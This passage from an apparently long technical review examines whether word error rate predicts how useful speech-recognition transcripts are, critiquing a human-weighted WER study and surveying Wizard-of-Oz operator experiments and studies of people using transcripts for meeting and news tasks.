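| WER, content words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| WER, function words | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| CER | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| CER, content words | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| CER, function words | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
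| Semantic similarity | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

People and Whisper base had almost the same WER on the audio alone, but people's versions were closer in meaning to what the speaker had said. People also did better on content words than on function words, while Whisper base did the reverse. Two transcripts with equal WERs can therefore preserve different amounts of meaning, at least as this similarity score measures it.

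In Mori and colleagues' table, large-v2 beat people on every measure, with higher similarity as well as lower WER, although they write that it shows a similar trend to the base model. On the sound alone, its WER was 0.14 for both kinds of words. So the imbalance that motivates a new metric appears only in the weaker recogniser, and even large-v2 is an old model by 2026 standards.

The significance tests are less clear than the averages. The researchers compared errors on function words with errors on content words, using a 5% threshold. For people, the difference had a p-value of 0.06 with errors counted in words and 0.02 in characters, so only the second is significant, although the researchers later describe the difference in WER as significant too. For Whisper base on the sound alone, the opposite difference was significant in words (p = 0.00 after rounding) but not in characters (p =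 0.77). Neither way of counting makes both differences significant. The researchers did not test whether the gap between the two kinds of words differs between people and Whisper base. That contrast is large (0.08 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, in WER), so a test might well have found it significant.

The character figures are probably more reliable here because Japanese has no obvious word boundaries, as Universal Dependencies' *UD for Japanese* explains. But the same word can be written in different scripts, so the researchers first converted everything to a phonetic script.

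The researchers also checked that people had taken the replies seriously. They used Athena-RR, a model trained to judge whether a reply fits its context. Because it handles only English, the researchers first machine-translated both the participants' replies and the sample replies from the dataset. The participants' replies scored 0.64 on average and the samples 0.56. The participants' replies were evidently no worse than the samples by this measure, but no person graded them. The averages also don't show whether participants who misremembered the remark wrote poorer replies. The researchers could have checked this, since they had a recall and a reply from every participant, and it would have been the closest to an outcome test that these data allow.

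### From recall to a weighted error rate

The next step was to turn the recalls into weights. A program counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech in each correct transcript. A regression then looked for the weights that best predicted Y, the total number of words the participant wrote down:

Y = β₀ × (number of nouns) + β₁ × (number of proper nouns) + β₂ × (number of verbs) + …

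The researchers left out a constant term. They reasoned that a kind of word people tend to ignore would add little to the total and so get a small weight.

They tested the regression by cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth, five times over. Its predictions were off by 1.53 words on average, compared with 1.70 for a model in which every weight was 1, and it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 55%. This is weak evidence that parts of speech matter, because a model with every weight at 1 predicts that people remember as many words as they heard. People forget, so a single lower weight for all words, say 0.8, might also have beaten that model without distinguishing nouns from particles.

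The final metric uses the weights from the round with the smallest error. Two versions of the paper give different values for some of these weights. The table uses the labels of Universal Dependencies, an international scheme for marking up grammar, with their Japanese meanings.

| Part of speech | Conference version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-final particles and some suffixes | 1.51 | 1.51 |
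| Adjectives | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Adverbs | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Verbs | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Nouns | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Determiners ("this", "that", "which") | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Auxiliaries | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Numbers | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Proper nouns | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Pronouns | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Punctuation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interjections | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Case and topic particles | (0.21) | 0.13 |
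| Coordinating conjunctions | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The figure in brackets is a guess. The conference version lists adjectives twice, at 1.41 and 0.21, and has no entry for case and topic particles, so 0.21 presumably belongs to them.

The researchers put these weights into the weighted WER that Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara had defined for search and called the result Human-WWER, a human-weighted word error rate.

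| | WER | Human-weighted WER |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Whisper base | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Whisper base with photo | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Whisper large-v2 with photo | 0.17 | 0.33 |

People now score better than Whisper base, as the researchers wanted. The researchers admit that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the weights to the same recalls they then scored. Fitting the weights on half of the participants and scoring the other half would have been a simple fix.

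The new metric makes little difference to a developer choosing a recogniser. Large-v2 beats the base model by a wide margin on both metrics. The metrics disagree only on whether the photo prompt helps the base model. With the prompt, WER improves (0.36 against 0.40) but the score on the new metric is slightly worse (0.57 against 0.56), a difference too small to base a choice on.

The size of the new scores is also puzzling. Large-v2's score rose from 0.12 to 0.28, even though its WER was only 0.14 for content words and the same for function words. Reweighting words within those groups could raise the score somewhat, but probably not to 0.28 unless the errors were concentrated in a few heavily weighted kinds of word. Punctuation may be part of the explanation, since it has a weight of 0.5 and belongs to neither group.

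### What the weights measure

Mori and colleagues conclude from the weights that people pay more attention to content words than to function words such as particles and auxiliary verbs, but particles have the highest weight, 1.51.

The labels partly explain the high weight for particles. Universal Dependencies' *POS tags* splits Japanese particles between different labels. Those that mark the subject, object or topic of a sentence count as adpositions, like English prepositions, and adpositions have a very low weight. The label "particle" covers words at the end of a sentence, such as *ne* ("isn't it"), and suffixes that turn a noun into an adjective. TurkuNLP's *PART*, a page of statistics on this label, lists *ka* among its most frequent words, and *ka* marks a question at the end of a sentence. A high weight for this label may make sense, because anyone preparing a reply needs to know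 whether the other person has asked a question.

The labels cause problems in other cases, however. The study counts the ending that means "not" as a function word because it is an auxiliary, and "who", "when" and "where" because they are pronouns. It also counts numbers as function words. A listener would notice if a recogniser turned "I'm not coming at five" into "I'm coming at nine", but by this definition the recogniser would have made only function-word errors.

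The regression's weight of 1.41 for adjectives means that each additional adjective in a remark goes with 1.41 additional words of any kind in the participant's answer. The weights are therefore not recall rates, which cannot exceed 1. In the turnip example, the participant left out the Japanese sentence-final particle *yo* but added *desho* ("right?"), which the speaker never said. The regression counts all words in the answer equally, so the added word offsets the missing one.

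The regression also doesn't check whether the recalled words are right. Someone who hears "set the alarm for fifteen minutes" and writes "set the alarm for fifty minutes" has written six words, the same number as someone who remembers it perfectly, so both recalls would have the same effect on the weight for numbers. A better analysis would line up each recall with the correct transcript and record whether the person kept each word. The researchers already had that alignment, since they needed it to calculate WER.

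With the current weights, the two versions of the paper give very different results for the alarm. Japanese has no articles, so the example in the table leaves out "the" and has five words.

| Error | Plain WER | Conference weights | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fifty" for "fifteen" | 20% | 0.90 / 4.53 = 19.9% | 0.21 / 3.76 = 5.6% |
| "album" for "alarm" | 20% | 1.12 / 4.53 = 24.7% | 1.12 / 3.76 = 29.8% |

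The revised weights penalize a wrong number less than a fifth as much as a wrong noun. Yet a system that misheard "alarm" as "album" would probably query the request, whereas one that misheard the number would set the alarm for fifty minutes without checking. Errors in numbers and names do a great deal of damage when a program acts on the transcript, so a developer who used these weights for a voice assistant would tolerate some of the worst mistakes. The human-weighted scores are the same in both versions of the paper, so perhaps only the printed table was wrong at first. If so, its errors still affected the words that matter most for many tasks.

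The low weights for numbers and names may reflect the material. Two-second remarks about a photograph probably contain few of either, so those weights would depend on a handful of examples, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. Participants also didn't need exact figures to keep the conversation going. They could reply "Wow, it's huge" without remembering how many kilograms a turnip weighed. Someone taking down a delivery address would listen differently, which is a reason not to apply weights from one setting to another. The researchers also expect attention to parts of speech to vary between languages.

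The negative weight for coordinating conjunctions is a defect, because in a weighted WER a recogniser would lower its error score by mishearing "and". Setting the weight to zero would fix this, but it would also mean accepting that the regression did not measure how important these words are.

### Hearing, memory and paraphrase

Even if a better regression had produced sensible weights, the weights would describe what people wrote down after composing a reply, which differs in several ways from what people took in while listening.

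Participants had to hold the remark in memory while they thought of an answer and typed it. Mori and colleagues accept this as a limitation, since nobody can reply and transcribe at the same time, and suggest brain recordings as a way around it. Participants could easily have forgotten function words in those seconds. A person who has understood "Look at this big turnip" may remember the idea and reword it, with whatever particles the new sentence needs. WER counts the changed words as errors even if the person heard every syllable.

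The instructions probably increased this effect. People who were unsure could enter a word, a phrase or just the topic. Someone who did this would type "big turnip" and leave out the grammatical words, and the analysis would then show that content words were recalled better.

The researchers argue that people could have transcribed clips this short in full if they had tried. They cite Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, but the transcribers in that study were professionals working on telephone calls, while the participants here were members of the public who heard audio from a noisy shopping mall once, on their own devices. Nobody in the recall experiment did only the transcription task, so we can't tell how much of the 41% error rate comes from mishearing.

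It would have helped to add one group that transcribed each remark immediately and another that knew about the transcription in advance but first spent the same amount of time on unrelated writing. If the second group also lost function words, memory alone would explain the result; otherwise, the case for selective listening would be much stronger.

Differences in the audio further complicate the comparison with Whisper. The researchers recorded the remarks with sixteen microphones. People heard a simple mix of all the channels, while the recognisers received a version processed to bring out the speaker's voice. Some of the participants' errors may therefore come from poorer sound. That makes their higher similarity score more impressive, but the figures do not compare human and machine hearing under the same conditions. And since each participant heard only one remark, a word missing from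 the answer could have been hard to hear or merely forgotten by that person. With several listeners per clip, the researchers could have separated the two causes.

### Selective listening in earlier research

Psychologists usually study selective listening with competing voices. The standard example is the cocktail party, where a guest follows one conversation and ignores the rest. In *Selective Auditory Attention Decoding in Naturalistic Conversations Using EEG-Based Speech Envelope Tracking*, Ivucic, Pahuja and colleagues (2025) had twenty participants listen to two speakers who took turns and ignore two others in the background. The researchers tried to tell from brain activity which speaker each person was following.

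A listener can ignore a voice because of its pitch or direction, but usually has to hear at least part of a word in a sentence before knowing that it is unimportant. The strong evidence that people attend to one speaker over another therefore only weakly supports the idea that they filter out particles.

Research on transcription errors is more relevant. Mori and colleagues cite studies in which both people and recognisers made more errors on content words than on function words when transcribing speech. Whisper base also made more errors on content words, but the participants in the recall experiment did not. Replying first seems to have changed which words people got wrong, though the change could have happened during listening or afterwards.

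People and machines can differ in how they hear speech, even when memory plays little part. In *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison with Human Perception Results*, Kong, Choi and Shattuck-Hufnagel (2016) played meaningless syllables such as "aba" and "asha" to twenty adults at six levels of white noise. Listeners most often confused consonants formed in different places in the mouth, such as "b" and "d", and least often those that differ in voicing, such as "p" and "b". A neural-network recogniser made more errors, but its types of confusion had the same order of frequency. An older statistical system was less consistent. In heavy noise both systems labelled most sounds as "s", whereas people gave no answer at the worst noise level.

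A listener who writes "ada" for "aba" has misheard it, because nonsense syllables cannot be paraphrased. The recall experiment is closer to real dialogue than a test with nonsense syllables, but a changed word could be a paraphrase rather than a mishearing.

### Whether the reply would have suffered

Even if the recalls perfectly recorded what people heard, they wouldn't show how replies change with the error rate, because all the participants listened to the original sound. The recalls had a WER of 41%, but the participants had written their replies before making those errors, possibly with the full remark in mind. The recalls therefore don't show that a dialogue system could manage with that WER.

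The group came closer to an outcome test in a companion paper from the same conference, *Dialogue Response Prefetching Based on Semantic Similarity and Prediction Confidence* (Mori, Kawano and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied systems that save time by guessing the end of a user's sentence and preparing a reply before the user finishes. Earlier systems counted a guess as correct only if it matched the full sentence exactly. The new system also accepted guesses that were close enough in meaning, so "What is the weather" could count as a match for "What is the weather like today?"

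People then compared replies to the guessed sentence with replies to the complete one, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Average naturalness, reply to guess (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Average naturalness, reply to full sentence (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.42 |
| Reply to guess judged more natural | 30% | 11% |
| Reply to full sentence judged more natural | 20% | 8% |
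| No difference, or judges split three ways | 50% | 81% |

So a language model can often write an equally natural reply without the user's exact words. This supports the idea behind the recall experiment with direct evidence from replies. But the researchers assumed accurate speech recognition and worked from correct transcripts, so the guesses contained no recogniser errors. The judges also rated naturalness, not whether users got what they wanted, and a reply like "I've set your alarm for fifty minutes" can sound natural and still be wrong.

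RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where the group works, lists 18 conference papers from the team for 2025 (RIKEN, 2025). None of them appears to follow up the recall experiment.

The existing material would be enough for a more direct test. The participants' recalls and Whisper base's transcripts have nearly equal WERs but differ in similarity and in which words are wrong, so comparing them could reveal a weakness in WER. New participants could see the photograph with a recall, a Whisper base transcript or the correct transcript, and write a reply without hearing the sound, much as human operators in other experiments have worked from a recogniser's text. Graders who know what the speaker said could then judge whether each reply fits. If people reply better from the recalls than from Whisper base's transcripts, the difference in errors matters for conversation and WER does not capture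 it. If they reply equally well, the human-weighted metric would be giving better scores for a difference that has no effect on the reply.

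## Experiments with human operators who see only the recogniser's text

Since at least 1999, researchers have had people reply to a speaker they can't hear, using only a recogniser's text. Most of these experiments cover a whole conversation rather than a single reply. The speaker has a task, such as crossing an unfamiliar campus or choosing a hotel, and the reader has to help. Researchers can observe how people cope with wrong words and whether the task succeeds despite them.

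### Removing one ability at a time

The method grew out of Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a person, the wizard, plays the part of a dialogue system before anyone has built it. Users normally believe the system is real. Designers use these experiments to learn how people would talk to a machine. But a wizard who hears the user rarely makes a recogniser's mistakes, so the conversations contain few of the problems a real system would face.

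Levin and Passonneau (2006), in *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions*, proposed making the wizard more like the machine in steps. They call this incremental ablation, after AI studies that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. One wizard reads the output of the recogniser and the language-understanding component but can otherwise act freely. Another must also choose from the system's own list of actions. The system handles a third set of calls by itself. They planned to collect all three kinds of call before and after an upgrade to the component that decides how to respond, and to measure task success, time and user satisfaction each time.

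Comparing neighbouring conditions shows where the losses occur. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Who handles the call | Success | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard who hears the caller | 90% | |
| Wizard who reads the recogniser's text | 85% | 5 points, from recognition errors |
| Wizard who reads the text and can only use the system's actions | 80% | 5 points, from the limited choice of actions |
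| The system | 55% | 25 points, from how the system chooses |

If the operator succeeds at the task from the recogniser's text, then the text and whatever else the operator knew were enough for the task. A team with this result should work on how the system chooses its actions rather than on the recogniser.

Levin and Passonneau published a plan but no results. Their six conditions do not include the wizard in the top row, and a test of the recogniser would need that wizard as a baseline.

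### Evacuation plans and campus directions

Teresa Zollo's *A Study of Human Dialogue Strategies in the Presence of Speech Recognition Errors* (1999) is the earliest experiment of this kind known to Passonneau, Epstein and Gordon, who summarise it in *Help Me Understand You* (2009). Seven pairs worked out an evacuation plan, with the wizard in each pair reading the recogniser's text, which had a WER of 30%. The recogniser made mistakes in 227 utterances, but the wizards signalled a failure to understand for only 35% of them. They ignored words unrelated to an evacuation and guessed others from their sound.

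*Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (Skantze, 2003) reports an experiment with eight pairs of Swedish speakers. The user had to walk from one department to another on a simulated campus and could see only the part of the map around their current position. The operator had the whole map but did not know where the user was. The recogniser's text appeared on the operator's screen, with lower-confidence words in paler grey. The operator answered aloud through a vocoder, which distorted the voice so much that users could not tell whether it was a man's or a woman's. Skantze used both the recognised text and the operator's response to judge how well the operator had understood each utterance, because a reply that showed no sign of trouble could still rest on a wrong guess.

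Both people knew about this arrangement, unlike in a normal Wizard-of-Oz experiment. Skantze chose operators who knew little about how dialogue systems usually handle errors, and gave them no instructions for handling them.

Each pair had five tasks, which produced 40 dialogues. These contained 736 user utterances, according to Skantze's thesis chapter, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*. The recogniser had a vocabulary of only about 350 words, and its WER was about 42%. The pairs still solved 80% of the tasks within ten minutes, and the operators fully understood more than half of the utterances. This was possible partly because some utterances were recognised almost perfectly while others were badly misrecognised, a difference that an average WER doesn't show.

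When the operators failed to understand an utterance, they usually knew it. Skantze distinguishes a misunderstanding, in which the listener believes a wrong interpretation, from a non-understanding, in which the listener finds no usable interpretation. Misunderstandings were rare, which matters because an operator who knows that an utterance is unusable can do something about it.

The operators responded to non-understandings in three ways, each about equally often. They admitted the problem or asked the user to repeat, they continued with the directions, or they asked about the user's position. In one case, the user said "I pass the wooden house now" and the screen showed "yes crossing address now". The operator asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign. The answer would help to confirm where the user was, even without the lost words.

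These questions worked better than the other responses. After a question, operators had significantly fewer non-understandings of the next utterance and more partial understandings, while after the other responses understanding stayed at its usual level. Users' answers to questions were slightly longer, averaging 8.6 words compared with 7.4 after the operator admitted not understanding or asked for a repeat. Skantze suggests that a question steers the user towards words in the recogniser's vocabulary and helps the operator interpret the answer. Repetition can fail when the recogniser has no model of a phrase. For example, it turned "that's right" into "west with", then into "that there with" when the operator asked the user to say it again.

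However, the operators decided when to ask a question, and they may have done so mainly when they already had a good idea of the user's position. An experiment by Bohus and Rudnicky, which the thesis chapter also describes, avoids this problem because their automatic system for booking conference rooms chose at random among ten responses whenever it failed to understand the user. Moving on to a different question led to the best recovery, so the benefit does not depend on an operator's judgement about when to do so.

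Skantze's users said afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them. In a regression that controlled for the time users needed and the number of failures the operator admitted, WER did not predict how successful users felt, although errors may well have slowed them down.

The rates at which people signal trouble are hard to compare across these experiments. Zollo's 35% is a share of all misrecognised utterances, whereas Skantze's figure of about a third is a share of the utterances that operators could not understand. *Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues, 2010) gives 5% for Skantze's operators, presumably as a share of all utterances.

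A larger gap in both experiments is that no operator worked from a correct transcript. Skantze's pairs failed at 20% of their tasks, and they might have failed at some of those tasks even with a correct transcript.

### Tourist information at four error rates

In *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel*, Williams and Young (2004) set the word error rate (WER) themselves. They told both participants that a recogniser was transcribing the user's speech for the wizard's screen. In fact a typist transcribed it, and a program then added errors. The program used one model of which speech sounds are easily confused and another of which words tend to follow each other, so that the errors would resemble a real recogniser's. The researchers could adjust its settings to produce a WER anywhere from about zero to very high.

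The wizard had a detailed map and other information about an imaginary town. The user had a simpler map and a task, such as finding a hotel that met several criteria or planning a day of activities. Each wizard worked with three users, and each user did four tasks, for a total of 144 dialogues.

| Error level | Wizards | Dialogues | WER per turn | Completed within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
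| None | 2 | 24 | 0% | 83% |
| Low | 4 | 48 | 32% | 83% |
| Medium | 4 | 48 | 46% | 77% |
| High | 2 | 24 | 63% | 42% |

Whether WER predicts task completion in these results depends on the range of WER. Completion falls by only 6 percentage points as WER rises from 0% to 46%, then by 35 points as WER rises from 46% to 63%. Reducing WER from 32% to zero would not have increased completion, but reducing it from 63% to 46% would have nearly doubled it. The correlation across the four WER levels, −0.76, does not show this difference.

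There were few dialogues, though. If we treat them as independent, the difference in completion between no errors and a low error rate could be as large as 18 points in either direction, so perfect recognition may have a real benefit that the flat part doesn't show. On the same assumption, the drop at the end is unlikely to be due to chance. But the dialogues were not independent, because two wizards handled all 24 at the highest error rate, and one slow wizard could have changed the result considerably. There is fairly good evidence that performance eventually collapses, but only weak evidence that it does so between 46% and 63%.

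Some tasks completed in time may also have been completed incorrectly. Williams and Young note that users had no way to check what the wizard told them. A user who ended the call satisfied with the wrong hotel may therefore have counted as a success.

The drop may have occurred because more misunderstandings went unnoticed at the high error rate and so could not be repaired. At the low and medium rates, the wizards rejected 15% to 25% of users' utterances and unknowingly accepted a wrong interpretation of another 5% to 15%. At the high rate, they accepted a wrong interpretation of 30% and at least partly understood only 35%. After a misunderstanding that the wizard had not noticed, users explicitly signalled a problem in at most about a fifth of their turns.

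Asking a question about the task seems to help at moderate error rates, but it can be harmful when little of the recognised text is right. When wizards at the medium error rate knew that something was wrong, asking such a question led to full understanding of the next utterance more often than trying to repair the lost one. At the high rate, questions led to more unnoticed misunderstandings and fewer noticed problems. Perhaps a wizard who expects a particular answer can find it in almost any garbled text.

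At the same WER, users also rated the recognition higher than the wizards did. The users never saw the recogniser's text and had to judge the recognition from the wizard's replies, so a skilled wizard could make a poor recogniser seem better than it was.

### Finding a book from a garbled title

A library's catalogue can make up for many words missing from the recogniser's text. The Andrew Heiskell Braille and Talking Book Library in New York takes most of its orders by telephone. Passonneau, Epstein and their colleagues used its catalogue of 71,166 titles to build a dialogue system called CheckItOut.

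In a pilot study, Passonneau, Epstein and Gordon gave each of three students a recogniser's transcriptions of 50 spoken titles and a file of the whole catalogue, with no time limit. The recogniser transcribed *Into the Night* as "Into than 9", a WER of 67%. The catalogue has 37 titles that begin with "Into the". Eighteen of them are three words long, and only two of those have a last word that begins with "n".

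Excluding the titles that the recogniser got completely right, the three students identified 67%, 72% and 72% of titles. Their texts had WERs of 69%, 75% and 83%, and the student with the worst text tied for the best result. With so few people, this may reflect the students' search methods more than any effect of WER. They looked for rare words, compared the lengths of titles and matched words that sounded alike.

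In the main experiment, seven students took turns as user and wizard. Users asked for books by title, in an order they chose after reading a short description of each book. The wizard could not hear them. A program compared the letters in the recognised text with every title in the catalogue and listed the closest matches. For "roll dwell", it listed *Cromwell*, *Robert Lowell* and *Road to Wealth*, the last of which was correct. The wizard could offer a title firmly or tentatively, ask a question, or give up.

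The researchers deliberately used a recogniser that they had not adapted to these speakers, and its WER was 71% over 4,172 requests. Even so, a program that always offered the first result in the list would have given the right title for 65.2% of requests. The right title appeared lower in the list for another 6.3% and was missing for the remaining 28.4%.

The researchers counted a wizard's response as accurate if the wizard offered the correct title when it was there, or asked a question or gave up when it was not.

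| Wizard | Accuracy | Offered the first result | Correctly offered nothing when the title was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| W4 | 86% | 70% | 64% |
| W5 | 81% | 76% | 43% |
| W7 | 73% | 76% | 14% |
| W1 | 73% | 79% | 16% |
| W2 | 72% | 74% | 10% |
| W3 | 70% | 81% | 20% |
| W6 | 70% | 86% | 3% |

A wizard who always picked the right title when it was listed, but never noticed when it was missing, would be about 72% accurate. Five of the seven wizards were within roughly two percentage points of that. W4 and W5 did better because they more often realised that the right title was missing.

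This kind of accuracy does not measure how often a wizard found the right book. If missing titles were equally common for every wizard, W4 found the right book for about 67% of requests, no better than most of the others. W4 stood out by making far fewer wrong offers. How much that matters depends on how callers feel about being offered a wrong book compared with being asked another question. In the students' points game, a wrong title lost a point and a thoughtful question earned half a point, and W4 and W5 finished with almost the same score.

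To find out what guided the wizards, Passonneau and colleagues trained decision trees, which predict a choice by checking one condition after another. The most important predictors were

- whether the search had found one strong match, a few fair ones or many poor ones
- how many titles it had listed
- the longest run of words that a title shared with the recognised text
- how many of the last three titles the wizard had got right
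- the system's own confidence in the recognition.

W4 was the only wizard whose questions a decision tree could predict. W4 tended to ask a question when the text was short, there was no single strong match, the recogniser's sound score was low, and either recent attempts had gone badly or no words matched. The trees show which cues were associated with a decision, but they do not prove that the wizard used those cues. The wizards never saw some of these scores, though the shading of the words on their screens gave them a rough idea of the recogniser's confidence.

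None of these cues is an error rate, which requires the reference transcript to calculate. For this library, a more useful recogniser score would be how often the search still puts the right title first. It is as easy to compute as WER, and it depends on the words that distinguish one book from another.

### When the exact words matter

Operators sometimes need to ask for the missing words. Passonneau and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieser, Kruijff-Korbayová and Lemon (2005) in which wizards acted as a music player with a database of 150,000 albums. With noisy text, they asked for clarification about twice as often as people do in similar human conversations. An operator guiding someone around a campus can usually ask about another landmark, but an operator acting as a music player has little other information to use when the album's name is lost.

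*Exploring non-understanding recovery* summarises work by Schlangen and Fernández that compared two tasks more directly. They inserted bursts of noise at random into the speech of pairs of people who were either dictating to each other or solving a problem together. The amount of noise was the same, but listeners asked for clarification much more often in dictation. They heard the speech instead of reading it, so this was not an ablated-wizard experiment, but it is still good evidence that the effect of losing a word depends on the task.

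Later studies examined the decision to ask in more detail. *Wizards' Dialogue Strategies to Handle Noisy Speech Recognition* (Ligorio, Epstein and Passonneau, 2010) extended the library experiment to full dialogues, in which wizards chose from a fixed set of actions. The wizards distrusted text that matched nothing in the database and used what they knew to ask more informed questions. In *Modelling Human Clarification Strategies* (2013), Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg trained models to predict whether a person faced with a recognition error would ask a question or carry on, and whether the question would be generic or targeted at the faulty part. If the number in an alarm request is unreadable, for example, "please repeat" is generic and "for how many minutes?" is targeted.

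An operator can ask a targeted question only if they know which part of the text is wrong. "West with" is obviously an error, but an operator who reads a wrongly transcribed "fifty minutes" in an alarm request has no reason to ask. These experiments mostly show operators repairing obvious errors. A recogniser that writes more fluent text could therefore be harder to work with than a less fluent one with the same WER, if its mistakes are harder to spot. The experiments did not test this.

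### From a human operator to an automatic one

A human operator's success does not show that a dialogue system could do as well with the same text. Not all people have the skill either, since W4 and W6 had the same search program and the same kind of text, but their accuracies differed by 16 points. Passonneau and colleagues suggest building systems that imitate the best wizard instead of the average one. The decision trees were a step towards this, but predicting W4's choices on recorded data is easier than making good choices during a call. The tree for all of W4's actions predicted them correctly 76% of the time. A large language model may do much better than those trees.

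Speed is another difficulty. A session of 20 titles took 15.5 minutes on average, or about 47 seconds per title. The students were playing for points, which gave them a reason to be patient. Skantze's users were also in an experiment, and many real callers would presumably hang up well before the ten-minute limit. None of these studies measured how long real callers would wait or how many questions they would tolerate. An automatic system could search and answer faster than a person, but each extra question would still take the caller's time.

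Users may also behave differently with a machine. Skantze defended telling users about the human operator by citing a 1993 experiment by Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon. Two groups spoke to the same kind of distorted human voice, but only one group was told it was a computer. The groups spoke differently at first, but many of the differences disappeared in later sessions. In *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System*, Thomason and Litman (2013) held users' belief constant and compared a system with a human wizard to one without. The users' words and tone of voice still differed. Users may therefore speak differently once a program replaces the wizard, so a WER measured with the wizard may not apply to the finished product.

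There appears to be no comparable experiment from 2024 or later, although recognisers have changed greatly since these studies. If the curve from the tourist-information experiment still holds, today's leading systems are all on its flat part for clear English, so an operator helping an English-speaking tourist would complete about as many tasks with any of them. The choice of system could still affect how long a call takes or whether the tourist gets the right hotel. Specialised models for Dagbani, Ewe and Twi, however, still have WERs close to the level at which Williams and Young's wizards failed at most of their tasks, so whether callers who speak those languages get any help could depend on a lower WER.

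## Controlled experiments: people using transcripts to do a job

The operators in those experiments could ask the speaker a question when the recogniser's text made no sense. Someone reading a transcript of last week's meeting can't, though playing the recording may help. A deaf person reading live captions may have only the text. Several research groups have measured how such readers' performance changes with WER, and their results range from no detectable effect to a clear loss at a WER of only 10%.

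### Finding decisions in recorded meetings

The strongest result against WER comes from the meeting experiment by Favre and colleagues. The 98 participants, students and office staff, played a newly hired manager. They had 25 minutes per meeting to find the decisions made in it. The meetings were about the design of a remote control and lasted 32 to 48 minutes. The screen showed a video of the meeting and a summary, a list of utterances taken from the transcript. Participants could click on an utterance to go to that point in the video. They noted every decision they found, with any arguments for or against it.

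Each participant worked on three meetings, one with a summary from the correct transcript and two with summaries from different recognisers' transcripts. The four recognisers had average WERs of 26.8%, 28.2%, 38.9% and 49.2%. The researchers balanced people and meetings across the transcripts with a Latin square.

Two judges, who had no time limit, listened to the meetings and agreed on a list of the real decisions and arguments. Markers then compared each participant's notes with this list and calculated a score:

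H = 2 × (decisions found) + (decisions partly found) + (arguments found) − 2 × (false decisions)

Someone who found five decisions, partly found two, noted four arguments and reported one decision that nobody had made would score 10 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 14. Two arguments are worth as much as one decision, so someone could make up for a missed decision by noting two more arguments.

WER had no statistically significant effect on the scores. The correlation between a meeting's WER and the average score was 0.017. People with the correct transcript did not always do better than people with an automatic one.

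### What the null result could mean

Favre and colleagues conclude that WER is a poor predictor of human performance. They still believe that transcript quality has a major impact on success, which would mean that WER fails to measure the quality that matters. But their data also fit a simpler explanation, that transcript quality hardly mattered for this job. If people do about as well with a transcript that gets half the words wrong as with a correct one, no measure of transcript quality can predict their scores, however it weights the words.

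This second explanation is worth taking seriously mainly because participants who could not make sense of the summary could watch the video of the meeting instead. In 25 minutes, they could watch between 52% and 78% of it at normal speed. Even a badly garbled line in the summary may have shown them where to click. No group worked from the video alone, so we can't tell whether the summaries helped at all.

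Participants also varied in how good they were at finding decisions and in whether they preferred to read or listen, which makes an effect of the transcript harder to detect. With only three meetings and five transcripts, the correlation was presumably calculated from 15 points, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.52.

Comparing the two recognisers with nearly equal WERs could have provided better evidence, but Favre and colleagues do not report separate scores for them. The experiment therefore shows that a large difference in WER need not noticeably affect people's work, but not that some other property of the transcripts did affect it.

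### A replacement metric that depends on the participants

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether a participant would find a particular decision. It combined 1,000 simple rules, each based on one feature of the participant, the meeting or the transcript. To test it, they trained it on four of the five transcript conditions and made predictions for the fifth. It did far better than a classifier that used only WER.

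The most useful features were the identities of the participant, the meeting and the decision, along with whether the utterance appeared in the summary. With these, the classifier could learn that one person was good at the task, or that nearly everyone missed a certain decision. This helps predict the results of the same experiment with another recogniser, but it doesn't help a developer choose between recognisers, because the participants and decisions are the same for all of them. It also doesn't help with a new meeting with new people. Favre and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to apply results from one task to another.

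The classifier still beat WER without these features. However, some of the remaining ones, such as utterance length, also reflect the meeting more than the recogniser. The features included separate error rates for topic words and function words, and removing all the variants of WER made little difference. This result is discouraging for weighted WER, but the task was a poor test of it because transcript quality may hardly have mattered.

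### Poor transcripts can cost time instead of success

In an older experiment, reported in *ASR Satisficing*, Stark, Whittaker and Hirschberg recorded what people did when a transcript was bad. Eight people browsed radio and television news in a program that let them read each story's transcript or play its audio. They had to summarise stories and judge which of five best matched a query. Each story had transcripts with 100%, 84%, 69% and 50% of the words correct.

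| | Two better transcripts | Two worse transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a task | 335 s | 390 s |
| Recording played | 37.9 s | 52.4 s |
| Time spent reading | 297 s | 337 s |
| Stopped using the transcript in its first paragraph | 0% | 16% |

The quality of people's answers did not differ significantly, but they took longer and listened more with the worse transcripts. They gave up on the transcript at some point in 23 of 32 tasks with the worse transcripts, compared with 5 of 32 with the better ones. The better transcripts saved time only when people judged which story matched a query, perhaps because people mostly listened when they had to write a summary.

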